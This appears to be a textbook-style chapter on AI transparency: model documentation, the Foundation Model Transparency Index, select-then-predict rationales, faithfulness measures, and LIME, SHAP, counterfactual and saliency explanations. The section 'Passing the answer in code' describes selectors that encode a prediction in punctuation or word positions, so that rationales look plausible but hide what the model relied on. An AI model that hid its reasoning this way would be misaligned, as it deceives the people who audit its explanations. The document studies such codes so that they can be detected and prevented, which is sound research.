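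A log of memory errors could reveal a flipped bit. In the simplest scheme, the computer stores an extra bit with each number to record whether its count of ones is even or odd. If 0101 becomes 1101, the count goes from two to three and no longer matches the extra bit, so the computer detects the error and can log the time and the memory location. One extra bit can't show which of the others flipped, but more elaborate codes can. Creel notes that balloon experiments use special hardware that detects and repairs flipped bits.

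Her other case is the use of arrest records to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose 50 people in each of two equally large groups commit an offence, and the police arrest 10 of them in one group and 20 in the other. A program that counts arrests will rate the second group riskier, although both offended equally often. The run's input log would show only how many prior arrests a defendant had, and that number would be correct. To find the bias, someone would need records of how the police made arrests in each group and an independent estimate of how many people offended. An ordinary accuracy test could miss it, because such tests often count a new arrest as proof of a new offence.

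Creel treats both cases as problems of run transparency, but the arrest bias isn't specific to any one run. It would recur on every machine, whereas a second run would be unlikely to suffer the same bit flip. An engineer can find the flipped bit in the machine's logs, but would need a history of the data starting long before the run to find the arrest bias.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. To replay an answer exactly, an investigator needs the model version, the random seed, the sampling settings and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions from the company. Users normally have only what they typed and the reply.

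### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Most people who depend on a model can't inspect its training or its logs, so they rely on what the developer publishes. Three types of document are common. The last column of the table gives matching items from the ISO/IEC standard on transparency.

| Document | What it describes | Typical contents | Matching items in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who collected the data and why, what each record contains, how people cleaned it, unsuitable uses | Provenance, properties, preparation, biases and limitations, maintenance |
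| Model card | A trained model | Type of model, intended uses, training data, test results for different groups | Building procedure, hyperparameters, data used, dependence on other models, computational costs |
| System card | A product built around one or more models | Safeguards, tests for dangerous abilities, known failures | Risk management, validation, measurements during use, logging, configuration management |

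Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. An engineer would need them, the building procedure and the data to repeat the training. Configuration management tracks which version of each component was in use, which helps to reconstruct a run. The problem with arrest records belongs in a datasheet, under provenance or biases.

These documents differ greatly in how much they contain. A model card can cover intended uses at length but leave out the model's size.

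### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored the companies that build such models on how much they disclose. The third edition of these scores, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and still appears to be the latest.

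The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover its use and effects. A developer earns one point for disclosing the amount of computation in the final training run, and another for disclosing the five largest sources of licensed data.

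The team contacted 23 companies, and seven sent in reports on their own practices. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two team members then independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could challenge their scores and add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

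The companies' final mean score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The companies met 69% of the indicators on releasing a model but only 26% of those on computing and 15% of those on the properties of training data. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, although many developers publish a model card or technical report. Six companies published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to tell which model they are using.

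The researchers note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But lawsuits can't fully explain why companies withhold this information, because IBM operates under much the same law and met every indicator on data. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to score higher than those that serve consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they may ask more questions.

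The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, added 55 and revised 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The team also scored four new companies, which averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 mean would be about 49. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74%.

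Some companies, however, disclosed less. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't. The Index's team points out in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

Scores also depend on which questions researchers ask. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public authorities, includes 21 questions based on the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The 39 models tested averaged 64% (26.9 out of 42). Llama 3.2, an earlier Meta model, scored 74% (31 out of 42), while Meta scored 31 out of 100 on the Index.

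### Open weights and later releases

Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights. Researchers can then examine a model's features and circuits, but having the weights doesn't show them what the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

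Islam and Zaman scored 41 open releases on 24 of the Index's indicators, all about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The average score was 8.9, and no release met all 24 indicators. The 27 releases that offered little beyond the weights averaged 5.2, while the 14 that also provided training code and data, or enough information to rebuild the data, averaged 16.1. Part of this gap exists because publishing code and data itself earns points.

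Newer releases were often worse documented than the ones they replaced. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. The documentation could also change without changing the total score. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained credit on three indicators and lost it on three others. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion from each. Later reports described the data only in broader terms, even when they included more detail about how Meta had processed it.

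The scoring is strict, so a release can get a zero for information that outsiders could find themselves. None of the 14 more-open releases got credit for stating which languages its data contained and in what proportions, but anyone with enough computing power could work this out for the releases that published their data.

### What a full score would leave unknown

IBM earned all 34 points for the resources used to build its model. It was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and it released its training code. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run.

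If IBM gained the five points it missed, a well-funded laboratory could repeat the training, but it would face the same learning opacity as IBM's engineers. None of the 100 indicators measures whether anybody can explain an output or say what a part of the network does. The closest ones cover disclosure of the architecture's details and access to the text a model writes before its answer.

A full score wouldn't guarantee complete information either. Several indicators cover only the five largest sources of data. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming who has it, such as the cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing an organisation chart earns as much credit as disclosing the size of the training data.

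Still, disclosure can reveal facts about a model that studying its weights might never reveal. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 exam questions right, including all 40 that were in its training data. It then got only 30 of the 60 new questions right, so 50% is a better guide than 70% to how it will do on unfamiliar questions. Anyone who knew about the overlap could make this correction without understanding the network. None of the 13 companies in the Index and none of Islam and Zaman's 41 releases met the indicator on such overlap.

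## Rationales that are part of the prediction

Even a full record of a model's training doesn't explain why it produced a particular output. Some researchers therefore build models that must select a rationale before making a prediction. A select-then-predict model does this with two neural networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, which are the rationale. The predictor receives only those words and gives the answer.

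### Learning which words to select

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design and tested it on beer reviews. Reviewers on the website BeerAdvocate rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately, but write one text that covers them all. A good rationale for a five-star appearance rating might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

Nobody shows the selector which words are right. The training data contain only texts and ratings, and training adjusts both networks to reduce this cost:

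cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of breaks

A break is any point where the text switches between selected and unselected words. In one setting, each selected word added λ₁ = 0.0003 to the penalty and each break added λ₂ = 0.0006. The six-word phrase about the colour has a break at each end, so its penalty is 0.0018 + 0.0012 = 0.003. Six words scattered through the review would have 12 breaks and a penalty of 0.009. With ratings that run from 0 to 1, the first penalty equals the loss from misjudging the rating by about a quarter of a star. The formula therefore favours short, connected phrases, provided they predict the rating well.

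The selector is hard to train because it either selects a word or leaves it out. A tiny change in its parameters usually leaves the selection and the loss unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The average loss over all possible selections does have a slope, but a review of 145 words, about the average length, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections, too many to average over directly. Lei and colleagues had the selector give each word a probability, drew a few selections at random, and made each one less likely in proportion to its loss. Selections with low loss gradually become more likely relative to those with high loss, but the estimates are noisy. The two networks also depend on each other, since the selector learns from the predictor's errors and the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes on. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call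 this a "chicken and egg" problem.

The beer experiment worked well by the standards of 2016. People had marked which sentences in 994 reviews were about which aspect of the beer. When the model selected 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. For smell and palate it selected 7% of the words, and 95% and 80% of those came from the right sentences. Another network, which gave each word a weight but still read the whole text, scored 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. Words picked at random would have scored less than 20%.

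Any word in a sentence about appearance counted as correct, even "the", so these figures show that the selector found the right topic, but not that it found the reason for the rating.

### What the design guarantees

The predictor cannot read unselected words. The beer with the pleasant colour also had "a limited amount of carbonation", and if the selector leaves those words out, they play no part in the predictor's calculation. An ordinary neural network comes with no such guarantee. Unselected words can still influence which words the selector picks, because the selector reads the whole input. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, make the stronger claim that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction, which is true of the predictor but not of the whole system.

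Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose that in the training data the word "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is. People who mark rationales would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so a selector trained on their markings would avoid it too. The selector could respond to "Iran" by passing on only "disappointed", and the predictor would then call the review negative. If the film had been about Hawaii, the model would have called the review positive. The rationale accurately shows the text the predictor received, but it leaves out "Iran", the word that determined the outcome.

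The design also leaves the predictor's calculation unexplained. Someone who reads the rationale "ruby red-amber color" can't tell whether the predictor responded to "ruby", to the whole phrase or to the number of words. In Creel's terms, a person learns part of what happened in one run, but not the algorithm of either network.

Short rationales can also be uninformative. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* that naming the most influential sentence helped a judge model predict how other language models would answer further questions, but naming single words hardly helped.

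### Passing the answer in code

The selector can also work out the rating itself and signal it to the predictor. Suppose it picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The predictor soon learns that a full stop means positive, and its predictions can be as accurate as the selector's hidden rating. This does better under the cost formula than a genuine rationale, because one full stop has a penalty of 0.0003 + 0.0012 = 0.0015, half that of the phrase about the colour.

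Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they admit they chose for effect. A model of this type correctly classified a beer's appearance as positive, and its entire rationale was a full stop.

It is harder to establish how often this happens. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54% for a design that trains the selector and predictor separately. In a second test, they used only the length of the selection and counts of capital letters and characters such as commas and dashes. These predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 58% of the time, compared with 51% for the same counts from the full review.

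So the selections did contain clues that no reader would notice. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that this doesn't prove the predictor used them. Some of the clues may also have an innocent explanation, such as reviewers tending to put praise and complaints in different places. But nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using them.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had a selector pick 10% of each beer review without regard to the rating. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real opinion. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns rather than learned a code. Still, a predictor that can fit meaningless fragments this closely could easily learn a code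 if a selector produced one.

### Measuring a rationale by deleting words

One way to test a rationale is to delete words and see whether the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets on which people had marked the evidence, defined two measures:

sufficiency = probability from the full text − probability from the rationale alone

comprehensiveness = probability from the full text − probability from the text without the rationale

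Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both use the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the review without the rationale. Its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Both are good results, though the name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient.

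DeYoung and colleagues applied these measures only to models that read the whole text and score each word's importance. They considered select-then-predict models faithful by construction, and checked only how well their rationales agreed with people's. Even if they had applied the sufficiency measure to these models, it wouldn't have detected a code. If the predictor gives 0.90 to "positive" whenever it receives a full stop, the full stop is a perfectly sufficient rationale by this measure.

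Deleting words can mislead in other ways. A review may call a beer both "delicious" and "excellent", and the model may use both words. Deleting "delicious" might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because "excellent" is still there, so a word that mattered looks unimportant. Words also change each other's meaning. Deleting "not" from "not bad" turns mild praise into a complaint, which makes "not" look like praise, though it isn't by itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* attributes such problems to the assumption in deletion tests that each part of the input contributes independently.

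A third difficulty is that the model learned from complete texts, so its output may change because a text with missing words is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. On one of the datasets, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, a model's confidence was on average 0.15 higher when it was given only the words that LIME ranked highest than when it was given the full passage. Researchers could retrain the model on shortened texts, as Hooker and colleagues proposed for images, but they would then be testing a different model from the one whose decision they wanted to explain. DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model and compared each score with the score for randomly chosen words, which is more informative than either score alone. On film reviews, deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.19 on average, while deleting random words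 lowered it by 0.06.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness and plausibility must be tested separately as well as defined separately. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who knew how the model had decided wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing a rationale with words that people have marked doesn't test faithfulness either, since a model may base its decision on things that no person would give as reasons, especially when it is wrong.

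ERASER used film reviews to compare LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that set how much each word counts at one step. Attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.42 against LIME's 0.28, where 1 is perfect. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest changed the prediction more, by 0.19 against 0.13 for attention weights, so the rationales from attention were apparently less faithful even though they were more plausible.

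An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

By these rules, the beer experiment didn't test faithfulness, and nor do the many later studies that score rationales by their overlap with people's markings. Liu and colleagues say that their kind of model is meant to explain how the text relates to the rating, rather than why a particular model gave its output. People's markings are a reasonable standard for that purpose, but someone who wants to contest a decision needs the reasons behind the model's output.

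Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, as Rudin also argued, so researchers can always find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Repeating this for every method achieves little. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

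This seems right for explanations that approximate a model, but the imaginary bank's formula can explain its own scores exactly. A scale of faithfulness also requires a choice of measure, and different measures can rank the same reasons differently. The applicant whom the bank refused had a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments. Compared with somebody who has no debts and has never paid late, the applicant loses 2 points for debt and 1.6 for late payments. Compared with a typical borrower, who might have a ratio of 0.4 and an average of half a late payment, the applicant loses 0.4 points for debt and 1.2 for late payments. Debt is the main reason in the first comparison and late payments are in the second, even though the formula is fully known.

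*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give in notices to customers. The paper argues that such choices need to be justified by what the explanation is about, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. A single faithfulness score would hide these choices.

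### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the steps. In their alternative, predict-select-verify, the predictor first makes a decision from the full text. The selector then looks for a short passage that leads the same predictor to the same decision. This guarantees that the passage supports the decision, but not that it contains all the evidence the predictor used.

Predict-select-verify also keeps the original model's accuracy, but it gives up the guarantee that unselected words never reach the predictor. On the IMDB reviews, three select-then-predict designs, which keep that guarantee, made between 13% and 22% more errors than comparable models given the full text. Selecting first doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. When Lei and colleagues used rationales to find similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, rationales with a third of the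 words worked slightly better than the full questions.

### Concepts instead of words

A concept bottleneck model works like a select-then-predict model, but passes on named concepts instead of words. Given a photograph of a bird, the first network estimates how likely the bird is to have red wings or a long beak, and the second predicts the species from those estimates alone. This suits images better than selecting pixels does. If the second network is a short formula, a person can follow the last step, correct a mistaken estimate and see whether the prediction changes.

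In the usual version, people have to label the concepts in the training images, and the model can use only those concepts. The first network remains opaque, so nobody can say how it recognised the red wings. Codes are possible here too, because an estimate of 0.73 carries more information than a plain "yes". If the two networks train together, the decimals may come to encode facts about the bird that have nothing to do with its wings.

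### What recent work has fixed

Training is easier than it was in 2016 because researchers now commonly use a smooth approximation, in which a word can be partly selected, instead of estimating slopes from random selections. Dai and Goebel let the predictor see only a yes-or-no selection, but compute the slopes as if the selection were smooth. They sharpen the approximation during training until it is nearly yes or no. They also train small models on the selections and predictions of a larger one, which made the small models more accurate on film reviews and images.

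Dai and Goebel's method does little to prevent the selection of words from acting as a code for the decision. It replaces each unselected word with zeros and then adds information about position, so the predictor can still tell where the selected words were. Jacovi and Goldberg's test showed that positions can carry information about the decision.

Liu and colleagues address this problem by adding a third network, an attacker. Given a negative review, the attacker searches for words that will make the predictor output "positive". If the predictor treats a full stop as praise, the attacker can easily find one, whereas a thoroughly negative review contains little real praise to find. The researchers then train the predictor to give both answers equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. The attacker usually succeeded before this training and about half the time afterwards, which is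 no better than chance.

The rationales also overlapped more with the words people had marked. The overlap score combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. For appearance, the original design's score rose from 49 to 58 out of 100, and scores improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews. Each text experiment used only one random starting point, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The overlap measures plausibility, so the fall in the attacker's success is better evidence against codes.

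*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) addresses a related leak in tabular data. Many designs replace an unselected fact with zero. Suppose an ice-cream shop makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 degrees. The selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that zero means warm. The predictions are then right, but on warm days the rationale omits the temperature, the only fact that mattered. In artificial data where the decisive fact split the cases evenly, two older designs identified it as important only about 51% and 58% of the time.

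To prevent this, they replace unselected facts with values drawn at random from the rest of the data. An unselected fact then looks like an ordinary value and can't easily serve as a signal. The new design identified the decisive fact in a median of 100% of cases. An earlier design, REAL-x, had also solved this problem by training the predictor separately, but it was worse at finding the other relevant facts on most of the artificial datasets.

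The results were weaker on records of 30,000 credit-card customers. The researchers generated artificial outcomes so that they knew which facts mattered, and made age the decisive one. The new design selected 87% to 96% of the relevant facts, but 28% to 39% of the facts it selected were irrelevant. It also relaxes the original guarantee, because the selector gives each fact a weight between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture of the true and the random value. A fact with a weight of 0.4 counts as unselected, though its true value still makes up 40% of the mixture.

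### Use with large language models

Strict select-then-predict designs still use fairly small networks. Dai and Goebel used BERT, a language model from 2018, and similar networks for images. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that the designs give poor rationales when built from pre-trained language models. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. For appearance, with 10% of the text selected, their best method scored 58 for overlap with people's rationales with small recurrent networks, but only 34 with BERT. The BERT version left out the penalty on breaks, so the change of network may not explain the whole gap. More capable predictors may also be better at recognising meaningless patterns.

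Liu and colleagues compared their small models with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, which they trained further on the same reviews. Llama had to output a verdict and quote the words that supported it. When the small models selected about 10% of the words, Llama's quotations overlapped with people's rationales slightly better than the small models' selections did for appearance, but worse for smell and palate. When the small models selected about 30%, the order was reversed. But Llama received the whole review, and its verdict could depend on words it didn't quote. Its rationale was therefore a self-explanation, without the guarantee that a select-then-predict model gives.

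The most similar systems in current use retrieve documents before they answer. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has a language model reason about the retrieved passages and then write up the useful information as a coherent narrative. A model that writes freely can state the answer outright, whereas a selector that can only pick words has to encode the answer in its choice of words. Hiding the original passages from the model that answers next would therefore guarantee very little.

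*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead restricts what the language model can write. When the model writes an opening bracket, the system switches it into a mode for extracting evidence from the retrieved documents. "Faithful" means that the evidence is true to the documents, but it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. The model may have learned the answer in training and quoted a passage that happens to agree. To find out whether the answer depended on that passage, someone would have to change the document and ask again.

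## Explanations computed after the prediction

Most models in use, like the bank's neural network, predict without first selecting a rationale. A separate program can compute an explanation afterwards without changing the model or its accuracy. Many of these programs only run the model on chosen inputs, so they don't need access to its parameters. Three of the best-known methods are easiest to follow on the bank's formula, where anyone can check the results.

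### A simple model of similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction in four steps:

1. It invents many cases by varying the real one, such as applicants with slightly different incomes and debts.
2. It runs the model on each invented case.
3. It gives each case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real one.
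4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the original model's output for invented case z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A case at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of 0.02.

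The refused applicant had an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two late payments, which gave a repayment probability of 0.40. In a narrow neighbourhood around this applicant, LIME would estimate that each late payment lowers the probability by about 19 percentage points. For an applicant with a score of 5, another late payment would lower the probability by less than one percentage point, because the curve that converts scores into probabilities is nearly flat there.

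The width matters more for a neural network. Suppose the network gives otherwise identical applicants a probability of 0.90 with no late payments, 0.85 with one, 0.40 with two, 0.38 with three and 0.37 with four. A straight line fitted to the middle three results, weighted equally, falls by 0.235 per late payment, while a line fitted to all five falls by 0.153. Neither line shows that the second late payment accounts for 0.45 of the total fall of 0.53. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest telling users how well the simple model fits the invented cases.

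LIME's developers tested it on product reviews, using classifiers they had trained to use at most ten words per review. They therefore knew which words mattered, and LIME found over 90% of them. They also deliberately built a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After seeing which parts of each image LIME had picked out, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The reliance on snow was an easy flaw to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show that LIME would help people notice a subtler one.

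### Dividing the difference from the average

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in a method called SHAP, which divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

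Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the inputs in S are known. The formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when input i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

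For the bank's score, the order makes no difference if the inputs are independent. Each share is the input's parameter multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.3 and half a late payment, for an average score of 1.9. The refused applicant's shares are:

- Income: 0.03 × (40 − 50) = −0.3
- Debt ratio: −4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.8
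- Late payments: −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2

Together they take the score from 1.9 to −0.4.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs, its share must not fall. LIME's usual weights can violate the first or third condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes as given v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of inputs, and that the choice of v affects the shares.

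The applicant's address shows why. The bank's formula ignores it, but suppose people in the applicant's district earn 40,000 on average. If v treats the inputs as independent, the address gets a share of zero and income keeps its −0.3. If v takes the correlation into account, revealing the address before the applicant's own income lowers the expected income from 50,000 to 40,000. Averaging over the possible orders of revealing the inputs then gives the address and income −0.15 each. This second result correctly describes what the address reveals about the score, but an applicant could easily misread it as proof that the formula penalises the address. Lundberg and Lee include the correlations in their definition of SHAP but assume independence in several of their approximations.

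### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to change for them to get a different result. The refused applicant would have succeeded with one late payment instead of two, or with an income of about 54,000.

To find such a change, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

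λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to the desired one, and the second is the distance from the original input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough. To measure the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between a person's value and the median) and adding the results.

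Which change is smallest therefore depends on how much other people vary in income and late payments. If the typical gap between people is 10,000 for income and 1 for late payments, the necessary raise of about 13,300 has a distance of 1.33 and having one fewer late payment has a distance of 1, so the latter is the smaller change. If incomes vary twice as much, the raise has a distance of 0.67 and is the smaller change. The applicant can't undo a past late payment, however. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, so that at least one may describe something the person can change.

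Wachter and colleagues tried counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When the distance measure ignored the inputs' different scales, one student needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. After they adjusted for scale, the same student needed a 2.9 and a much better exam score. Once they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, while those for white students left race unchanged. They therefore warn that an attribute may matter to a decision even if the counterfactual doesn't change it.

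The smallest change that makes a network reclassify a photograph is often too slight for people to see, so it gives them no usable reason for the decision.

### Three rules the methods can confuse

These methods give different information about a prediction. LIME estimates how the output varies among similar cases. Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the average for a reference group among the input features. A counterfactual describes one change to the input that would lead to a different decision. Each method can give the same explanation for models that follow different rules.

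Suppose a model's only inputs are whether an applicant has high debt and whether they have late payments. The refused applicant has both problems, and the reference applicant has neither. The table shows three rules that all give the refused applicant a probability of 0.40. LIME gives the refused applicant a weight of 1, each version with one problem removed a weight of 0.37, and the version with neither problem a weight of 0.135.

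| Rule | LIME, for each problem | Shapley value of each problem | What would reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, but 0.40 with both problems | −0.37 | −0.25 | Removing either problem |
| 0.90, but 0.40 with one or both problems | −0.13 | −0.25 | Removing both problems |
| 0.66, minus 0.13 for each problem | −0.13 | −0.13 | Removing either problem |

The first two rules give the same Shapley values, although paying off the debt would secure the loan under the first and make no difference under the second. The last two rules give the same LIME weights, and the first and last give the same counterfactuals.

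An analyst who used all three methods could tell these rules apart, but still wouldn't know which algorithm a neural network used to carry one out. Networks with quite different parameters and intermediate steps can give the same output in all four possible cases.

### Image explanations that ignored the model

For images, a common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a classification. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, because moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

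In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, one layer after another from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomised. Two other methods produced maps in which a bird was still recognisable after many layers had been randomised, though the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original. An edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps.

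In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. The network had learned nothing that would help it classify new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in images of handwritten digits. Someone judging the highlighted image by eye could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

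*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the first test's results depend on the images. The paper used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, the object's outline may be the right thing to highlight. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation in particular, but a map that passes either version of the test may still be wrong, since nobody knows what the correct map is.

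Even an accurate saliency map does not show how the network uses the highlighted pixels. Rudin gives the example of a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She also criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label, because readers then can't see that the maps for wrong labels are just as convincing.

### How often explanations disagree

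Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a loan refusal for which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

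Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. If an applicant has exactly the average debt ratio, the ratio's Shapley value in the bank's formula is zero, because debt explains none of the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. LIME would still give debt a large weight, because a lower ratio would raise the score. Almost all the data scientists in the interviews accepted that the methods' numbers aren't comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which inputs matter most. This example shows that correct calculations can disagree about that too.

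On the credit data that Pratama and Tseng studied, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng reject the common idea that combining the two makes an explanation more robust, because averaging two conflicting rankings creates a third that neither method produced.

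Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the three most important inputs under SHAP differed, and in 8.0% the two models had none in common. On census data, sex could be among the top three for logistic regression but not for a tree-based model, so an audit might flag only the first. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so the disagreement isn't a fault in SHAP. But an explanation of one model is weak evidence about why the person deserved the result.

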